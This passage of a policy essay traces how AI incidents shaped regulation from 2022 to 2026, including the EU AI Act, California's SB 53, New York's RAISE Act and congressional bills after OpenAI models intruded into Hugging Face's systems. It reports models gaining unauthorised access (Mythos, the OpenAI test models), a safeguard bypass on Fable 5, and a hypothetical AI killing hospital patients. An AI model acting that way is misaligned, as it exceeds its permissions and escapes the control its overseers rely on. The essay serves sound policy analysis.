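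Existing powers can also make a new rule unnecessary. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, without needing a vote in parliament, within days of a leak that exposed users' conversations and payment details. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy, corrected several violations and resumed it that spring.

### Speed, scope and durability compared

The table measures each delay from when the incident became widely known.

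| Incident | Who had a grievance | Power or draft at hand | Rule | Delay | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, the Pope's jacket, glue on pizza | Few people, except over Tay | None for chatbots; labelling drafts for images | None traceable | – | – |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Judges | Court rules | One judge's order | 3 days | Courts still punish fake citations under general rules |
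| "Heart on My Sleeve" | Record companies, artists | 1984 law on likeness | ELVIS Act | 11 months | In force |
| Gemini on Modi | The prime minister's government | Platform rules | Advisory | About 1 week | Permission requirement dropped after 2 weeks |
| Gemini's historical pictures | Conservatives | Control of federal purchasing | Executive order | 17 months | Applies to federal purchases |
| Sewell Setzer's death | Parents | No California chatbot bill | SB 243 | 12 months | Stricter law signed |
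| Fake nudes of schoolgirls | Victims, parents | State laws on real pictures | Take It Down Act | 18 months | In force |
| Biden robocall | Voters, a president | 1991 law, open inquiry | FCC ruling | 18 days | Less binding on courts |
| Grok's sexualised pictures | Women, children, parents | Platform laws, an unused British offence | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia | About 2 weeks | Blocks lifted, other measures continuing |

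The amount of damage does not predict how quickly governments respond. Measures that took less than a month came from a judge, ministries and a regulator using existing powers, after incidents as different as an insulting answer and thousands of sexualised pictures. Statutes took about a year or more whether the damage was small, as with the song, or large, as with the suicides. The executive order on "woke AI" took longer than most orders because its supporters first had to win an election.

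The responses to serious harms and to low-damage incidents differ more clearly in scope. SB 243, Adam's Law and the Take It Down Act place duties on a whole class of companies and set penalties for ignoring them. After the low-damage incidents, authorities mostly regulated one courtroom, federal purchases or, briefly, untested models in India. The ELVIS Act is the exception, since it applies to any maker of voice-cloning tools that does business in Tennessee, wherever it is based, and an organised industry backed it.

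The victims' age may explain this difference as much as the damage does. The strongest laws in the table followed harm to children. Their parents campaigned effectively, and few politicians wanted to vote against protecting children. The Belgian case suggests that an adult's death can have much less effect, although one case from another country is weak evidence.

Rules lasted best when legislators had added them to an existing body of law or when someone kept pressing for them. India's permission requirement had neither advantage. California's chatbot rules are the only ones in the table that became much stricter over time. The parents there were still campaigning a year later, and the legislature had a weak law of its own to improve.

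## What moved the rules for frontier AI from 2022 to 2026

The laws on chatbots and fake images followed harm to identifiable people, but rules for frontier AI mostly concern harms that have not happened, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The European Union, California and New York all adopted such rules before any model had caused a catastrophe. The US Congress had adopted none by early December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion.

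### Federal strategy before ChatGPT

AI had already failed in public many times by 2020. Police had arrested people because of faulty face recognition, hiring software had discriminated against women, and a self-driving car had killed Elaine Herzberg. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examined whether events like these had influenced federal AI strategy. It covered 63 documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages, that the US government had identified as important to its AI policy.

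The documents refer to 274 events that might have drawn attention to a problem. Nearly 96 percent concerned the economy, foreign competition, technical progress or similar subjects. Only 10 documents mentioned a scandal, a disaster or another social harm, while 40 mentioned an economic or military event. Officials rarely paid attention to events in which AI had hurt somebody, and they almost ignored warnings from famous people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

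One person did all the sorting, and Schiff used a looser definition of a focusing event than Birkland did. Most of the documents came from executive agencies, so scandals may have influenced legislators without appearing in the documents.

Of the 63 documents, 57 discussed ethics, so ignorance of the subject does not explain why they neglected harmful events. Ethics was the main theme of only 12. The solutions they proposed were mostly research, better access to data, more cooperation and more training for workers. Schiff suggests that officials had few ethical proposals that seemed both technically workable and politically acceptable. If so, even after a shocking incident in those years, officials would have had no proposal ready to adopt.

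### ChatGPT and the European rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The launch was a capability surprise, like Sputnik, rather than a case of something going wrong. Developers had been using similar models for some time, but ChatGPT let officials and millions of other people try one themselves.

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted AI systems by their intended use, with strict rules for purposes such as recruitment and policing. A model that can write poems, computer code and legal letters has no single intended use, so the proposal largely didn't cover it. The member states noticed this gap before ChatGPT launched. They had spent months drafting a joint position that covered general-purpose AI but left the exact duties for later, and they adopted it six days after the launch.

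In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed specific duties for developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties and preferred voluntary codes, partly because they feared binding rules would hold back young European developers. Negotiators reached a compromise in December, and the AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

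Under the final text, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These duties began in August 2025, and the act allowed the Commission to impose fines from August 2026.

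Comparing the drafts shows what changed, as it does for the American drug law of 1938. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and the final act has a chapter on them. ChatGPT probably explains most of the chapter's growth, although the subject was already on the European agenda. The timing was also lucky for supporters of regulation. If ChatGPT had come out two years later, they would have had to reopen a finished law instead of amending a bill.

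### Britain and the United States in 2023

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that proposed no new AI law and left the subject to existing regulators. By November it had hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of frontier AI and set up an institute to test the most capable models.

*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes the change to a perceived crisis. After the releases of late 2022 and early 2023, talk of AI as an existential threat to humanity spread widely. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Cheung's account is plausible, though the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also wanted Britain to have a leading role in AI. The perceived crisis led to an institution and a summit but no binding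 rule, and Britain still had no general law on frontier AI in late 2026.

The United States went a little further in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to tell the government when they trained the largest models and to share safety test results. According to the Associated Press, Biden had become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI. The film probably mattered less than *WarGames* did for Reagan, because Biden's staff had been working on AI policy for months.

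President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The European rules took longer to adopt but are harder to undo because they are part of a statute.

### How California and New York acted without a catastrophe

In 2024 both chambers of California's legislature passed the state's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety plans, submit to outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, but he agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

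Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. The experts had no AI disaster to cite, so they relied on the history of tobacco and oil companies that had withheld evidence of harm, and on AI developers' own tests, in which models were becoming more useful to people with dangerous intentions.

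Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow these recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Several things made SB 53 easier to pass than SB 1047. The leading companies already published safety plans voluntarily, so the law only required them to continue, and Anthropic endorsed it. States also remained free to regulate AI because the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

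SB 53 is much weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed. It does not require outside audits or a way to shut a model down. The absence of a disaster cannot fully explain why the law is weaker, because California's legislators also removed outside audits from that year's chatbot bill, even though children had died in that case.

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, later complained that lobbying by OpenAI, the investment firm a16z and others had produced a version that lets companies hide incidents (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Bores was defending his own earlier draft, but the final law was in fact less demanding.

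Both laws set high reporting thresholds. A company generally has to report an incident only if it risks killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Mackenzie Arnold of the think tank LawAI told Booth that only "the most grievous incidents" would be reported. California also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if they show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which a company could dispute. Both states therefore wrote laws about catastrophes that had not happened and left out most of the smaller incidents that might warn of one.

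### Mythos and a short-lived export control

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because the model was too good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

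The announcement had high signal value, although the model had done no known damage to the public. A company that holds back a product gives up sales, which makes its warning more convincing than one that costs it nothing. Sceptics could still see the announcement as good publicity for a powerful product.

Anthropic also disclosed that month that Mythos had gained unauthorised access during internal use. Booth reports that Anthropic found out when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park. The story is at least as funny as it is alarming, and no binding rule followed it.

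In early June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The order focused on cybersecurity, the danger Anthropic had described. Mythos probably contributed to it, though the only evidence is the order's timing and subject.

Later that month, the Commerce Department went further and placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. It did so after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic had released for general use. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls before the end of June, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

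This was a binding federal measure against frontier models, and it followed a research finding that had injured nobody and had not gone viral. It resembles the fast responses to Dolly and to the chatbot's answer about Narendra Modi. The officials acted quickly because they already had the power they needed, and they dropped the measure just as quickly once it had also shut out American users.

### Two bills in two days

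In July 2026, OpenAI models under test gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems, with limited damage. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July. No law clearly required OpenAI to disclose this. An employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". The July incident differed mainly because it reached an outside victim, which had already gone public and called the police.

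On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills on frontier AI.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. It would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", in the words of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out the details:

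- The bill covers a system if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.
- Companies would report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.
- The department could order a company to slow a system down or shut it off, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.
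- A company without a working switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day.

Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the other bill, the FRONTIER Act, and Democrat Lori Trahan was among its original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including published risk plans, independent audits and incident reports.

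News reports connected both bills to the intrusion, but two days is little time to write a bill and find a sponsor from the other party. The House also usually leaves for its summer recess in late July, and members often introduce bills just before they go.

The FRONTIER Act was drawn from the broader Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan had published on 4 June, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the earlier draft already required developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The drafters had anticipated something like the July incident almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed it.

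The history of the Kill Switch Act is less clear, but its sponsors had probably settled most of the text before the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill covers only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a model's weaknesses, and only systems that companies offer to others. The intrusion began in a structured test of a model that OpenAI had not released, and a bill written in response to it would hardly have left it out. The sponsors may instead have excluded tests to avoid discouraging companies from running them, but this is less likely. SB 1047 had also included a compulsory off switch two years earlier, so the idea was not new.

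Still, the intrusion drew attention to both bills. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said no law guaranteed that a company could shut down a system that escaped human control, a statement that would have attracted less interest a month earlier.

The incident's effect on legislation is clearest in August. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that, because of the intrusion, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat who had helped to release the June draft, wanted to add provisions on containing AI models. He also wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. Like Copeland and Chapman after the elixir deaths, he tried to change an existing proposal in response to an event.

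### The warnings of September

Senators' interest in the intrusion grew sharply in September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was resigning from Anthropic and said the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Other current and former employees publicly expressed fears about the technology they were building.

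Two days later, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the intrusion, and Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) links both actions to the intrusion and to the concerns Coxon had raised. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a regulator set safety rules.

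Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal then asked congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, which would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. They argued in their letter that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do. They had introduced the bill in September 2025, about ten months before the intrusion gave them a new argument for it.

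Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, credits the employees' warnings with reviving several existing bills, including Lieu's and Trahan's. Coxon had not revealed an accident or identified a victim, but resigning on grounds of conscience can itself signal that a concern is serious. The warnings and the July incident made each other more believable, so it is hard to say how much the warnings would have mattered without the incident.

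Solender notes that the parties in Congress now cooperate mostly in crises, and gives the example of the 2022 gun safety law, which followed a school shooting in Texas that killed 19 children and two teachers. The Hugging Face intrusion caused far less grief and left no bereaved parents to keep pressing for a vote.

### Why Congress did not vote

By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none of them had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House did pass a bill in mid-September on the cost of supplying electricity to data centres. Members may have found that vote easier to explain because voters see their electricity bills every month.

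Republican leaders opposed quick action on safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears about AI destroying humanity were overstated, that companies could "self-police", and that a moratorium would give China the lead. Trump called the danger a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the election.

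Senate leaders sounded more open but promised little. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), the majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly lunch, even though it was in the news. No bill seemed to have enough support to pass.

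Supporters of regulation were also divided over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The June draft would have overridden for three years state laws on the development of AI models, including parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Many companies wanted one national standard. Safety groups feared that Congress would replace the only frontier rules in force with weaker ones, and one group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the responsible Senate committee, also opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

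In 2026 many members of Congress agreed that frontier AI needed some oversight, but they disagreed on whether states could continue to provide it. A similar dispute over scope had blocked a federal cloning ban after Dolly. An incident that makes the danger more vivid does little to settle such a dispute and may harden it, since each side can cite the incident as proof that its proposal is urgent.

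Not every company was opposed. In September a senior OpenAI executive endorsed independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI, which had caused the incident, was now supporting one of the main provisions of the FRONTIER Act. It may have changed its mind, or it may have preferred a federal bill that would limit what states could demand.

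### The Senate hearing

A subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Hawley said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes the intrusion as the hearing's main example of why the problem was no longer hypothetical.

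Much of the discussion was about who should pay for damage. Hawley favoured the ordinary rule that whoever breaks something must pay for it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that existing laws on negligence, faulty products and deceptive business practices might already apply, but that clear legislation would be better than many confusing court cases. Criminal laws are especially hard to apply because they usually require proof that a person intended the act. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay even if nobody had been careless.

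The proposal might not have covered the July incident, which injured nobody. A campaign group had sued OpenAI in California the day before the hearing, seeking an order to stop further intrusions rather than money. OpenAI called the lawsuit completely without merit.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Another witness described a near miss at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where an attacker had used AI. The attack failed because the utility had taken a basic precaution that many small American utilities might not have taken.

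Several senators worried about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked in its own economy. Senators could take the Hugging Face incident as evidence that models might escape control, but it had no bearing on what China would do, which was the deciding question for some of them.

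### A voluntary accord

On 15 September Johnson said that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. The title overstates what the accord contains, because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

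On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Trump had dismissed the danger as a hoax only fifteen days before the signing. The intrusion, the employees' warnings, pressure from senators and the approaching election coincided in those weeks, and the public record does not show which mattered most in his reversal. The accord's outside auditors resemble those in the FRONTIER Act. Officials in a hurry seem to have used an idea others had already developed, as is usual.

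A voluntary accord can make a statute less likely because it lets opponents say that companies are already doing what a law would require. Johnson took this position before anyone had signed an accord. An accord can also have some legal force. Ohm's point about deceptive business practices suggests that a regulator might act against a company that publicly promises an audit and does not carry it out. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and state attorneys general.

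### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. WilmerHale put the count at 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few still undecided. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, but mainly on lost jobs, electricity bills and the safety of children who use chatbots, all harms that voters can see in their own lives. The firm's list of campaign issues does not include models that escape human control.

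The new majority takes office in January 2027 and can then hold hearings and demand documents without Republican votes. WilmerHale expects it to examine how companies test their models. Passing a law is harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 55 Democrats would need at least five Republicans. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects any AI law to face a possible veto from an administration that wants light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. On WilmerHale's count, the Democrats would need 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators.

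Supporters of both July bills are in a stronger position now. House Democrats elected Lieu as caucus chair, the fourth-highest post in the party's House leadership. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act to pass before the old Congress ends, but it was still in committee in late November. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep state laws that protect people better than the bill does and override only weaker ones. That change would remove the safety groups' main objection but probably lose the bill some industry support. The revised text had not been published a week later.

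Unlike the intrusion, the election therefore made political conditions more favorable to regulation, though the voters responsible were mostly worried about other issues.

### What the Hugging Face incident caused

The table shows how the incident scores on the five outcomes that distinguish news coverage from lasting rules. The last column gives a judgement about what would probably have happened without the incident.

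| Outcome | Position in early December 2026 | What the incident added |
|---|---|---|
| News attention | National coverage in July and again in September | Most of it in July, part of it in September |
| Hearings | A Senate hearing, a Senate investigation, a House request for a briefing | A large share |
| Bills introduced | Two on 23 July, among dozens on AI | An audience and perhaps the timing, but little of the text |
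| Binding rules adopted | No federal statute on frontier AI | Nothing so far |
| Rules still enforced years later | Too early to judge | – |

The pattern matches older research on Congress, which found that public concern tracks hearings more closely than statutes. It is also too early to conclude that the incident won't lead to a law. Congress took thirteen months to pass the video rental law and about seventeen to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, while four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure.

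Earlier events without victims contributed to binding rules on frontier AI. ChatGPT's launch led European lawmakers to expand a bill they were already considering, and a research finding led the Commerce Department to impose export controls, which needed no new legislation and lasted a few weeks. A proposal was also ready when the Hugging Face incident occurred, but the Speaker would not schedule a vote and the president could veto it. The limited damage may have made it easier for them to wait, but their stated reasons were competition with China and the cost of regulation, and they might have raised the same objections after a more harmful incident.

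If Congress passes a frontier law in 2027, its text will be better evidence of the Hugging Face incident's influence than people's accounts, which will probably credit the incident. Audits, risk plans and incident reports were already in the June draft, so including them in the law would show little. Rules on containing models during internal tests would show much more, because Subramanyam asked for them in response to the intrusion. The Kill Switch Act, as introduced, could become law and still not apply to an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

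## Whether frontier AI rules need a disaster first

Many people who follow AI expect governments to leave its most powerful developers largely unregulated until a disaster happens. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes an AI company's chief executive who expected no government action before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive considered this the best case because the alternative was that governments would never act. But in September 2026, members of the US House from both parties called for urgent regulation, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026).

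The pessimists' argument has two premises:

- Governments bind a powerful industry only after it has done serious harm.
- Frontier AI has not yet done harm on that scale.

If both are true, binding rules on frontier AI will have to wait for a disaster.

### Whether governments act only after serious harm

The European Union, California and New York all adopted binding rules on frontier AI before any catastrophe, and Congress protected video rental records after an incident that embarrassed one judge. The claim that governments act only after serious harm is therefore false if taken literally.

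A defender of the argument could reply that such rules cost the industry little. SB 53, for example, mostly requires leading developers to continue what they already did voluntarily. A more plausible claim is that governments impose costly rules over an industry's opposition only after serious harm. This claim would help explain the veto of the tougher SB 1047, but it also has exceptions. The EU kept duties for developers of general-purpose models although France, Germany and Italy objected. The 1987 treaty on the ozone layer made chemical companies cut production of a profitable product before anyone could identify a person it had harmed.

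Serious harm does not guarantee a rule either. The ginger extract "jake" disabled tens of thousands of Americans without leading to a new drug law. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the more recent example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in the laboratory. Some biosecurity experts had warned about it for years before COVID-19. Scientists still dispute whether a laboratory leak started the pandemic, but even a small chance of that seems like a good reason to ban the riskiest experiments. In August 2025 such research still faced few restrictions worldwide, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. The subject had also become more partisan, which may have made a ban harder to pass than before the pandemic.

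The argument also assumes that the industry resists regulation. In September 2026 technology executives were asking for rules while Trump and Congress held back, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Russell says the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both want to stop, but only if everyone else does. A company in that position has a reason to want a binding rule, since a government can hold its rivals to the same limit. However, a company's support for a particular bill that would slow it down is better evidence of what it wants than a general call for regulation, which commits it to nothing.

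Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress on *global* rules may become possible only after a crisis. This narrower claim is harder to dismiss. The United States prefers to shield its AI companies, China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models and training methods, and smaller powers worry about losing access to the technology. California's legislature did not need China's agreement to pass SB 53, so the state laws provide little evidence about whether rapid progress on global rules requires a crisis.

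### Whether frontier AI has already done serious harm

"Harm on that scale" has no agreed meaning. Chatbots may have contributed to several suicides, and an attacker used chatbots to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican records. People who count these harms will conclude that the disaster has already begun, but others can always say the latest harm was too small, which makes the argument impossible to refute.

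A threshold fixed in advance would settle what counts as a disaster. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets one at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. No publicly known failure of a frontier model has clearly done that much harm, so by this standard there has probably been no frontier AI disaster yet.

But a disaster could pass the threshold without anyone recognising AI's part in it. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, the policy writer Leicht points out that people notice the failures caused by a large cyberattack long before they ask what tools the attackers used. An attack that relied on AI might look like the work of an unusually capable gang. Officials would then tighten security at power companies and hospitals, and by the time investigators had identified the model, attention would have moved on. Leicht therefore wants policy organisations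 to invest in establishing quickly whether AI contributed to a harm.

Better safeguards could also prevent the smaller disasters that people expect to serve as warnings. If a model refuses most dangerous requests, amateurs will give up, and the people who get past its defences will be determined and well funded. Leicht thinks the first noticeable misuse could therefore be very destructive.

*If Anyone Builds It* reaches a similar conclusion about AI that escapes human control. A system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will probably involve a weaker system. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping make a biological weapon, for example, companies might find it convenient to say that the model was too stupid to notice and that the answer was a more intelligent one.

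Waiting for a disaster therefore works only if several things go right. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70 percent chance that a survivable disaster comes before an irreversible one. If it does, there is a 60 percent chance that officials connect it to AI while people are still paying attention, and then a 50 percent chance that they adopt a rule that addresses the larger danger. The chance that waiting works is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 percent. Advocates can raise the last two probabilities by preparing, but they should not want to raise the first by making a survivable disaster more likely.

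### Whether a smaller incident or a deliberate warning is enough

Some campaigners for AI safety reply that nobody needs to die before legislators act. Legislators could wait for a bad drug to harm other people, but an AI catastrophe might kill them too. On this view, the main obstacle is legislators' inattention, which a harmless incident or a public statement by experts can overcome.

Officials can take a danger seriously and conclude that they must get the technology before their rivals do. Campaigners sometimes cite nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before the first test. The American government responded by building the bomb. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed nuclear disarmament but could not agree on terms, even though they had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

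The record on AI partly supports the campaigners. The 2023 statement on extinction preceded Britain's summit and testing institute, and the employees' warnings of September 2026 revived bills in Congress, but neither had led to a binding national law by early December 2026. Deliberate warnings can evidently put AI on the political agenda, but so far they have done less to get rules adopted.

Other campaigners doubt that even a deadly incident would persuade people who didn't already understand the danger. They imagine an AI system that kills several thousand intensive care patients because it has decided that this would reduce suffering and cost. The news would arrive one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut, another a software update, and some families would suspect murder. By the time investigators identified the cause, much of the public would have settled on another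 explanation or might be arguing about end-of-life care.

This scenario is fictional, but similar things have happened. The experts who studied the near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had the technical knowledge to understand it but failed to warn other plants effectively. After the elixir deaths of 1937, by contrast, the head of the Food and Drug Administration could immediately explain why existing law was inadequate.

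The argument goes too far if it requires the whole public to understand AI risk beforehand. ChatGPT surprised millions of people who had never thought about it, and European legislators expanded their bill within months. It may be enough for a few officials, or experts they trust, to have an explanation ready.

A prepared explanation can also be wrong. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. The book's online supplement suggests that prepared politicians might likewise use a minor AI disaster to secure a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). That is possible, but Iraq also shows that people with a plan ready can use a disaster even if the plan doesn't address its cause.

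### What Chernobyl and the ozone hole suggest about treaties

People who compare past shocks have proposed five conditions that make an international agreement more likely: an existing institution, a clear cause, damage that crosses borders, aligned political interests and a ready solution. Wilkinson and colleagues propose a similar list, emphasising how leaders describe the crisis, whether someone has legitimate authority to act, whether procedures for coordination already exist, and whether the main players have compatible incentives.

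On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two binding conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that may spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries ask for and provide help.

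The speed depended on earlier work. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, and the agency had published guidelines on notification and emergency help in 1984 and 1985, after Three Mile Island. The conventions also did not address reactor safety, and governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994. Even that treaty leaves regulation to each country and relies on governments reviewing one another's reports. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

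The ozone layer is a better test of whether agreement needs a disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply.

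In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Nobody could name a person whom the ozone hole had injured. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole, and strong evidence that CFCs were responsible arrived weeks after the signing.

| Condition | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
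|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | IAEA | UN Environment Programme, Vienna convention | National testing institutes, but no comparable treaty body |
| Clear cause | Yes | Strongly suspected | Varies, and often depends on what companies disclose |
| Damage across borders | Fallout over much of Europe | Expected | Possible, but not yet on a comparable scale |
| Aligned politics | Soviet Union under pressure to be open | US government and the largest producer favoured limits | United States and China competing |
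| Ready solution | IAEA guidelines | Proposed cuts, with substitutes expected | Drafts on reports and audits, but no accepted way to verify limits on training |

The ozone treaty shows that an agreement does not require identified victims or a settled cause. Both cases had an institution and a proposal, which fits the case histories of national laws, but two famous successes can't establish that either is necessary. COVID-19 shows that an enormous death toll is not enough. After about three years of negotiation, governments adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 without the United States, and they postponed the difficult part on sharing pathogens and vaccines.

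The largest difference between CFCs and AI is how much companies and governments lose by restricting them. DuPont, the biggest CFC producer, supported international limits from 1986 and thought it could sell substitutes if regulation created a market for them. If an AI company gave up building a more capable model, it would have no substitute that earned as much money or gave its government the same military advantage.

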